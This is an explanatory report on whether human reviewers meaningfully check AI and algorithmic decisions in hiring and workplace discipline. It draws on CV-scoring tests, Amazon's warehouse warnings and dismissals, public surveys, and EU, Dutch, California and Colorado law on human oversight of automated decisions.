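If an employer rejects everyone who scores below 6, the same legal officer CV could pass or fail. When Privacy International set this threshold on Talenteria, the software rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

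Both platforms gave written summaries with their scores, but didn't explain how they turned the information in a CV into a number. One Talenteria candidate got 7 out of 10, with a summary that listed less than three years of relevant experience, below the seven needed for a higher score. A recruiter could check the years of experience against the CV, but not whether they should lead to a 7 or a 5.

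Reviewers should be able to correct random variation in scores, because the CV stays the same when its score changes. A recruiter who reads the CV before looking at the score can judge it independently, but this doesn't help applicants whose CVs the software moves to a reject folder that nobody opens. An employer could score each CV several times and ask a recruiter to read any whose scores fall on both sides of the threshold, but this wouldn't catch mistakes that the software makes every time.

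Privacy International believes it found one such mistake, a preference for CVs written by AI. CVs that ChatGPT wrote from the job descriptions scored higher on both platforms than the human-written ones, even though they contained placeholders for the degree subject, which a reviewer would notice immediately. But the researchers tested only one ChatGPT CV for each job, and the 3.67-point gap they highlight is between the highest score for an AI-written CV and the lowest for a human-written one.

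Their criticism of a Manatal score is less convincing. The score rose from 60% to 70% after they added a requirement to know one of the six official UN languages, although the CV listed no language qualifications. English is one of the six, so a CV written in English could reasonably satisfy the requirement.

The researchers used free trials and invented applicants, so their tests don't show how real recruiters treat the scores. At the time, recruiters could accept a low-scoring candidate but couldn't edit the score. Privacy International worried that a second recruiter might later see the low score and assume accepting the candidate was a mistake. Talenteria replied that it had since updated its AI models and scoring, and now lets recruiters override the match score with their own. It also said employers shouldn't use its product as the sole basis for hiring or rejecting anyone. Manatal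 didn't respond.

### Disputed review in Amazon's warehouses

In September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, a US federal agency that enforces labour law, about a worker's complaint over his dismissal. The lawyer said Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors" (Lecher, 2019, *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*, The Verge).

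Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at a Baltimore warehouse between August 2017 and September 2018. The warehouse had about 2,500 full-time employees in 2019, according to a Verge excerpt in Slashdot's *Amazon's Algorithm Automatically Fires Inefficient Warehouse Workers*.

Amazon denied that an automatic system dismissed anyone and said supervisors could override the process. It called the lawyer's statements an error and said it was working to correct the record with the Board, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. KUOW also reports that managers could stop a warning if they accepted a worker's explanation for an absence, but that the system dismissed workers automatically after several warnings, according to the letter.

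The number of dismissals doesn't show how much managers reviewed. Amazon would have dismissed 300 people whether the software proposed 310 dismissals and managers blocked 10, or it proposed 600 and they blocked 300. And if the software sends a warning unless a manager stops it, rather than waiting for a manager's approval, a busy manager can let it through without looking at it.

Later evidence shows that managers were involved and that their involvement could make discipline harsher. In July 2022, Reuters reported on court records showing more than 13,000 warnings, suspensions and dismissals in a year at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, which had about 5,300 employees. At a New Jersey warehouse, a worker who was off task for six minutes received a reprimand during the same shift. Amazon said the write-ups Reuters described didn't reflect its current policies, and acknowledged that some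 managers had wrongly disciplined workers instead of coaching them.

A December 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP) gives the clearest example of a review. On December 22, 2023, Amazon's system recorded 48 minutes of unexplained idle time for a worker between 7:30 and 12:10. The worker told a manager he had needed the restroom several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, confirmed the restroom had been open, and issued a first written warning for the remaining 34 minutes.

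The manager listened to an explanation and changed the figure, so this was not rubber-stamping. But the manager apparently excused only the walking, not the time in the restroom. A worker at one Amazon warehouse told the committee's staff that more than 30 minutes led to a written warning there. If the same limit applied here, excusing four more minutes would have prevented the warning.

Managers sometimes asked workers about idle time days or weeks later, when workers found it harder to remember what had happened. One worker kept a timer on their watch, and another carried a notebook in case a manager questioned their time. Without such notes, the manager may have little evidence to check the software's record against.

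Managers also had reasons not to be lenient. Some had to check on the slowest workers every shift, and one said these checks were a crucial part of how her own managers judged her. When a warehouse missed its productivity goals, managers had to explain the failure to site and regional leaders. A manager who often excused idle time could expect awkward questions about output, though the committee's staff didn't show that Amazon punished managers for doing so.

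Checking the data may not show whether discipline is fair, either. Amazon told the committee that it compares workers with others who do the same work in the same building, and that the slowest 5% may face discipline. A manager can confirm that a worker is in this group, but some workers will always be in it, even if everyone works hard.

Amazon paused discipline for speed and errors in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. An internal team found that managers then wrote more warnings about behaviour, attendance and safety. The committee's staff took this as a sign of a focus on discipline. The increase could also reflect new safety rules and more absences, so it doesn't prove that managers were replacing the software's warnings with their own.

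Workers can also be unable to find a reviewer after a decision is made. *The Amazon That Customers Don't See*, a New York Times investigation (Kantor, Weise and Ashford, 2021), describes how Amazon's system for managing leave jammed during the pandemic and sent out many notices accusing workers of abandoning their jobs. Staff scrambled to save those workers' jobs. But Dan Cavagnaro, whom Amazon mistakenly fired while he was trying to return from leave, couldn't reach anyone to help. Amazon acknowledged that it had fired some people by mistake but wouldn't say how many.

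The same investigation found that Black workers at the Staten Island warehouse were almost 50% more likely to be fired than white workers, based on internal records from 2019. Amazon said it couldn't confirm the data without knowing more about the source. The published figure combines dismissals for productivity, misconduct and absence, so it doesn't separate what the software flagged from what managers decided.

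Amazon also uses cameras and AI to flag mistakes by workers who handle stock. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) reported that Amazon describes the algorithm as 95% accurate, although the company disputed other parts of the story. Even at that accuracy, many flags could be wrong. If a worker handles 1,000 items and makes 10 mistakes, and the software is right about 95% of the mistakes and 95% of the correct placements, it would flag about 10 mistakes and 50 correct placements. A manager who accepted every flag would wrongly blame the worker in about five cases out of six.

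These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Workers are more likely to talk to journalists, or go to court as drivers for Uber and Ola did, when they think a company has treated them badly. A worker whose manager cancels a mistaken warning has little reason to do either. Amazon described the problems in the New York Times investigation as outliers. To check this claim, outsiders would need a record of every warning and dismissal the software proposed, including those that managers stopped.

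### What the public wants

Few Americans want AI to make hiring decisions alone, and many don't want it used even when a person decides. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a survey of 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final hiring decision without human supervision, while 34% would let it assist. For each of five kinds of decision, including hiring, loans and parole, 45% to 54% said AI shouldn't be used at all.

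A promise of human review would therefore leave about half of the public unsatisfied. The Rutgers researchers weighted their online sample to match the population, but it wasn't random, so small differences between their percentages mean little.

In an earlier Pew survey of around 11,000 adults, in 2023, more than 70% also opposed AI making the final decision in hiring, according to Tech Brew's *Survey finds most Americans say no to use of AI in hiring* (2023). Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* reports that a majority opposed it for firing too. The Pew and Rutgers surveys asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether opposition has grown.

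In a June 2026 survey for the staffing firm Express Employment Professionals (2026), 92% of US hiring managers said their company was committed to preserving a human element in the workplace. Both hiring managers and job seekers wanted human judgment in layoffs and workplace disputes. The firm makes its money by supplying workers, so it may have an interest in these findings. A commitment to "a human element" also doesn't require anyone to review a particular decision.

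In the Rutgers survey, 76% of respondents said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. Applicants told only that AI is in use wouldn't know whether anyone reads the applications it rejects, and workers wouldn't know whether a manager can cancel a warning.

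## Laws and court rulings: how regulators tell real review from a formality

Under European and US rules, a decision increasingly doesn't count as human just because a person approved it. Most rules also require that the reviewer could change the result, and several take into account what the reviewer looked at besides the AI recommendation. Employers may have to prove what they claim about their reviewers. One Dutch court accepted Uber's description of its reviewers in 2021, but another found it insufficient in 2023.

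Laws and rulings are useful evidence because a judge or regulator has to say what counts as review and who must prove it happened. Laws and rulings don't measure whether reviewers correct more errors than they create, or how common sham review is.

Some laws require human review. Others impose duties only when software decides alone or strongly influences the decision. A real review process reduces an employer's obligations under these laws, which gives employers a reason to exaggerate how much their reviewers do.

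### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, belongs mostly to the first group. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

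Article 22 has exceptions, for instance when the automated decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article therefore covers human review both before a decision and on appeal.

European data protection authorities said in guidelines revised in 2018 that one click by a recruiter isn't enough to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's output without influencing the result doesn't count as human review.

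The EU's Court of Justice went further on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always leads to refusal.

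The Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know, but it could say that it hadn't made a decision.

The same gap exists in hiring. Suppose a software company scores applicants from 0 to 100, and an employer's recruiter confirms the rejection of nearly everyone below 60. By the court's reasoning, the score could be the automated decision, even though a recruiter confirmed each rejection. But the ruling was about credit, and the court didn't say how often someone has to follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

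Even near-total agreement doesn't prove rubber-stamping, so to recognise a formality, a court needs evidence of how the reviewer worked.

### What Uber and Ola said their staff did

Dutch courts examined that kind of evidence in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in the United Kingdom and Portugal because it suspected them of fraud. The drivers argued that software had in effect dismissed them, which would entitle them to an explanation of how the software worked.

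Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour. It said that specialists on a risk team in Kraków, Poland, then investigated, and that it closed an account only if two of them agreed. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found that the decisions weren't solely automated.

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that Uber had described a procedure but had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and they had closed the drivers' accounts without talking to them first.

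Requiring two people to agree may add little protection when both look at the same flagged trips, because the second reviewer may make the same mistake as the first. In the flight simulations that Kupfer and colleagues cite, adding a second crew member didn't reduce automation bias. A conversation with the driver could have added new information, such as an innocent reason for an unusual route.

Uber would have had a stronger case if it had shown how often its staff rejected the software's flags. If staff had cleared 30 of every 100 flagged drivers, it would have been hard to call their role symbolic, though that wouldn't have shown that they cleared the right drivers. The ruling also doesn't show whether the drivers had committed fraud, because it concerned their right to information about the decisions.

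The district court had already found that no person took part when Ola's software deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips it classed as invalid. The appeal court also required Ola to explain its fraud probability scores and the earnings profiles it used in allocating rides. Each of these decisions matters less than a dismissal, but a driver who gets fewer good rides for months may lose a lot of income without ever receiving a decision to appeal against.

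### European laws that require review

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes most systems for selecting applicants, evaluating workers, and deciding on promotions and dismissals. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, an employer that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

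These duties don't yet apply to AI used in employment. The Act set a start date of August 2, 2026, but an amending package called the Digital Omnibus moves it to December 2, 2027.

The Act requires conditions that should make good review possible, but it sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. Awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself, since the warning in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment led participants to check more but didn't clearly improve their choices.

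The Platform Work Directive is stricter but covers only digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and food delivery apps. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any other decision that is equally harmful. The platform must give written reasons, and if the worker asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks. EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law.

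The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff for effective oversight and protects those staff from dismissal or discipline for overriding automated decisions. That protection addresses the fear of blame that can stop reviewers from correcting errors they notice. It probably can't remove subtler pressure, such as a boss who keeps asking why a reviewer reinstates so many drivers. Warehouse managers like those at Amazon don't get this protection, because Amazon isn't a labour platform for its warehouse employees.

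### California: corroborating a decision to discipline

California's SB 947 regulates discipline and dismissal at employers of any size. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. A press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as the first such law in the United States (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026).

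The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. If the person can't corroborate the decision, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use that output for the decision.

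The reviewer can corroborate the decision with other information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. But the law also allows them to use the same data the system used. Suppose a faulty scanner records a warehouse worker as idle for 40 minutes, and the system recommends a warning. A manager who checks the scanner's log will find the same 40 minutes and may consider the warning corroborated. Checking maintenance records or talking to the worker could reveal the fault, but the law doesn't require the manager to do either.

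An earlier version of the bill came closer to requiring this. In June, it would have required a reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). The legislature later dropped that requirement. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's summary of the bill, says a manager will need to review evaluations, files and interviews, but the final text lists these only as possible sources.

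Other changes weakened the bill. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the legislature removed workers' right to sue and replaced "worker" with "employee". The June version had explicitly covered independent contractors. The bill had also entitled workers to a copy of the previous 12 months of their own data, but it now entitles employees only to a description of the data the system used.

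The law doesn't define "solely" or "primarily", so the burden of proof will matter a lot. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. A manager's memory of having looked at a file may not be enough proof, so employers have good reason to keep records.

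An employer that primarily relied on a system must tell the employee in writing that it did so and that a person corroborated the output. But an employer that believes it didn't primarily rely on the system doesn't have to send this notice, so the employee may not know there is anything to complain about. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

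The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that employers increasingly use these systems without oversight. It cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions about workers, such as raises and layoffs. Of those, 20% let it make final decisions without human input, which would be 12% of all managers surveyed. Like MyPerfectResume, ResumeBuilder offers a tool for writing resumes, and its figure is at best a rough guide. The committee also described a California software developer who was locked out of his workplace by a system because of a data error and missed three weeks of pay before his employer resolved the problem.

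A business coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce replied that complying with the bill would be costly and that any mistake could lead to expensive lawsuits, even for the smallest employers. The coalition said it understood concerns about automated tools alone deciding to dismiss people, but argued that the bill went well beyond those cases. It also feared that the bill would discourage tools that can reduce bias.

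The coalition objected to the June version. The final law addresses part of its complaint by removing workers' right to sue. Research by Avery and colleagues gives some support to the coalition's point about bias, since an AI tool's shortlists included more women than recruiters' did. But that research was about hiring, which SB 947's rules on human review don't cover. The coalition is right that the law reaches beyond fully automated dismissals. The unions wanted this because, if the law covered only those, an employer could avoid it by having a manager approve every dismissal without checking any.

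California also has new privacy rules on automated decisions, which cover hiring and apply from January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only when software makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules exempt businesses below thresholds such as annual revenue of about $28 million, unless they handle or sell a lot of personal data.

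### Colorado: presuming that a visible score mattered

Colorado's law on automated decisions, SB26-189, can apply even when software only assists a human decision-maker. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers employees and job applicants who live in the state. The law applies when software "materially influences" an important decision about someone, which Zweifel-Keegan explains to mean that the software is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

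The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. The rules presume that a software-generated score, rank or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or during that decision.

An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. According to Staney, relevant evidence includes that this person:

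- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the AI output also counts.

One example in the rules is a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager hires the top person on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

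Putting the burden on employers makes sense because they have the evidence. A rejected applicant can't know whether a recruiter spent ten minutes or ten seconds on their application. However, most of the evidence the rules require is about the reviewer's effort. A recruiter could read every work sample and still follow most of the software's wrong recommendations.

Treating overrides of the AI as evidence of real review is also risky. An employer could encourage a few needless overrides to make its review look independent, and some applicants would lose their places as a result.

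An earlier draft offered a choice between two standards, which differed mainly in how hard it would be to rebut the presumption, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that one proposed way to rebut it was to show that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the AI output. Of all the tests regulators considered, this one is the closest to the practice with the best experimental support, and it would have produced better records than a statement written after a complaint. It isn't among the kinds of evidence that Staney lists from the adopted rules.

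Businesses objected to the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to narrow the presumption to match the statute. Crenshaw also asked for at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and the start of employers' duties, and complained that the state had published no figures on the cost of compliance.

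If an employer can't rebut the presumption, it must tell a rejected applicant within 30 days what role the software played. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) included a sample notice for a worker denied a promotion. The notice states that two people reviewed the automated system's decision and that the reasons were her evaluation and test scores. Uber could truthfully have sent its drivers a similar notice, because it discloses that people were involved but not whether they looked at anything the software hadn't.

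The applicant can also ask for a human review of the decision, which the employer must provide if it is commercially reasonable. Staney reports that the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review, and that AI can't assist in it. The ban on AI assistance should prevent a new AI recommendation from influencing the second reviewer. An employer that rebuts the presumption avoids these duties, so applicants have no right under this law to a second review if a person reviewed their case carefully the first time.

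Colorado can't yet enforce any of this because xAI has challenged the law, and a court order prevents enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling. Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and employers get 60 days to fix a violation. Even if a score influenced a decision, that doesn't show that the employer discriminated.

### The tests applied to 40 warnings in an hour

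Suppose software at a warehouse proposes 40 written warnings for idle time, and a manager approves all of them in an hour, an average of 90 seconds each. The table shows how this manager would do on the five main tests and how well experiments support each test.

| Test | Where it appears | The manager with 40 warnings | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | GDPR guidelines, AI Act, Platform Work Directive, California's privacy rules, Colorado | Passes if the manager can cancel a warning | Weak: freedom to adjust advice made predictions slightly worse |
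| Independent information | Colorado; optional under SB 947 | Fails if the manager sees only the software's log | Indirect: recruiters chose better finalists when they had new information |
| Enough time | Colorado | Probably fails, unless each case is very simple | Weak: only a correlation in simulated hiring |
| Competence | GDPR guidelines, AI Act, Platform Work Directive, California's privacy rules, Colorado | Depends on whether the manager knows the work and how the software counts idle time | Mixed: training helped in flight simulations, but experience didn't reliably help recruiters |
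| Records of the review | Needed in practice to meet the burden of proof in Colorado and under SB 947 | Fails if the only record is 40 approvals | None for records alone |

Reviewers need authority despite the weak support for it, because a manager who can't cancel a warning can't correct a mistaken one. But having authority doesn't ensure that reviewers correct errors. Sele and Chugunova's participants used their freedom to change good recommendations as well as bad ones.

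The case for giving reviewers independent information is stronger, since those participants had only the facts that the algorithm had. But the new information that helped Aka and colleagues' recruiters came from AI. The result therefore supports giving reviewers more information, though it doesn't show that they would use it to correct a wrong recommendation.

Whether the 40 warnings are lawful depends heavily on which law applies. SB 947 clearly covers them if the warehouse is in California and the warnings date from July 2027 or later. The manager could argue that checking each warning against the log corroborated it. If the manager didn't check anything, the employer would have to show that it hadn't primarily relied on the software, which would be difficult with no other record of why it disciplined these workers. If each warning counted as a separate violation, the penalties would total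 $20,000.

Article 22 might not apply to a single warning, because the warning's effect may not be serious enough. It would more likely apply if the warning led automatically to dismissal. It is also unclear whether Colorado's law applies, since it covers decisions about matters such as selection and pay, which a warning may not affect. Yet a third warning could be the reason for a worker's dismissal months later. A manager who carefully reviews that dismissal may check only whether the worker has three warnings, not whether the first should have been cancelled.

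Suppose that four of the 40 warnings are wrong because of faulty scanners. A manager who compares each warning with the scanner log will catch none of them, even if the check is honest. SB 947 lets an employer use this check instead of asking each worker what happened, which might catch most of the errors. At ten minutes per worker, the 40 conversations would take nearly seven hours.
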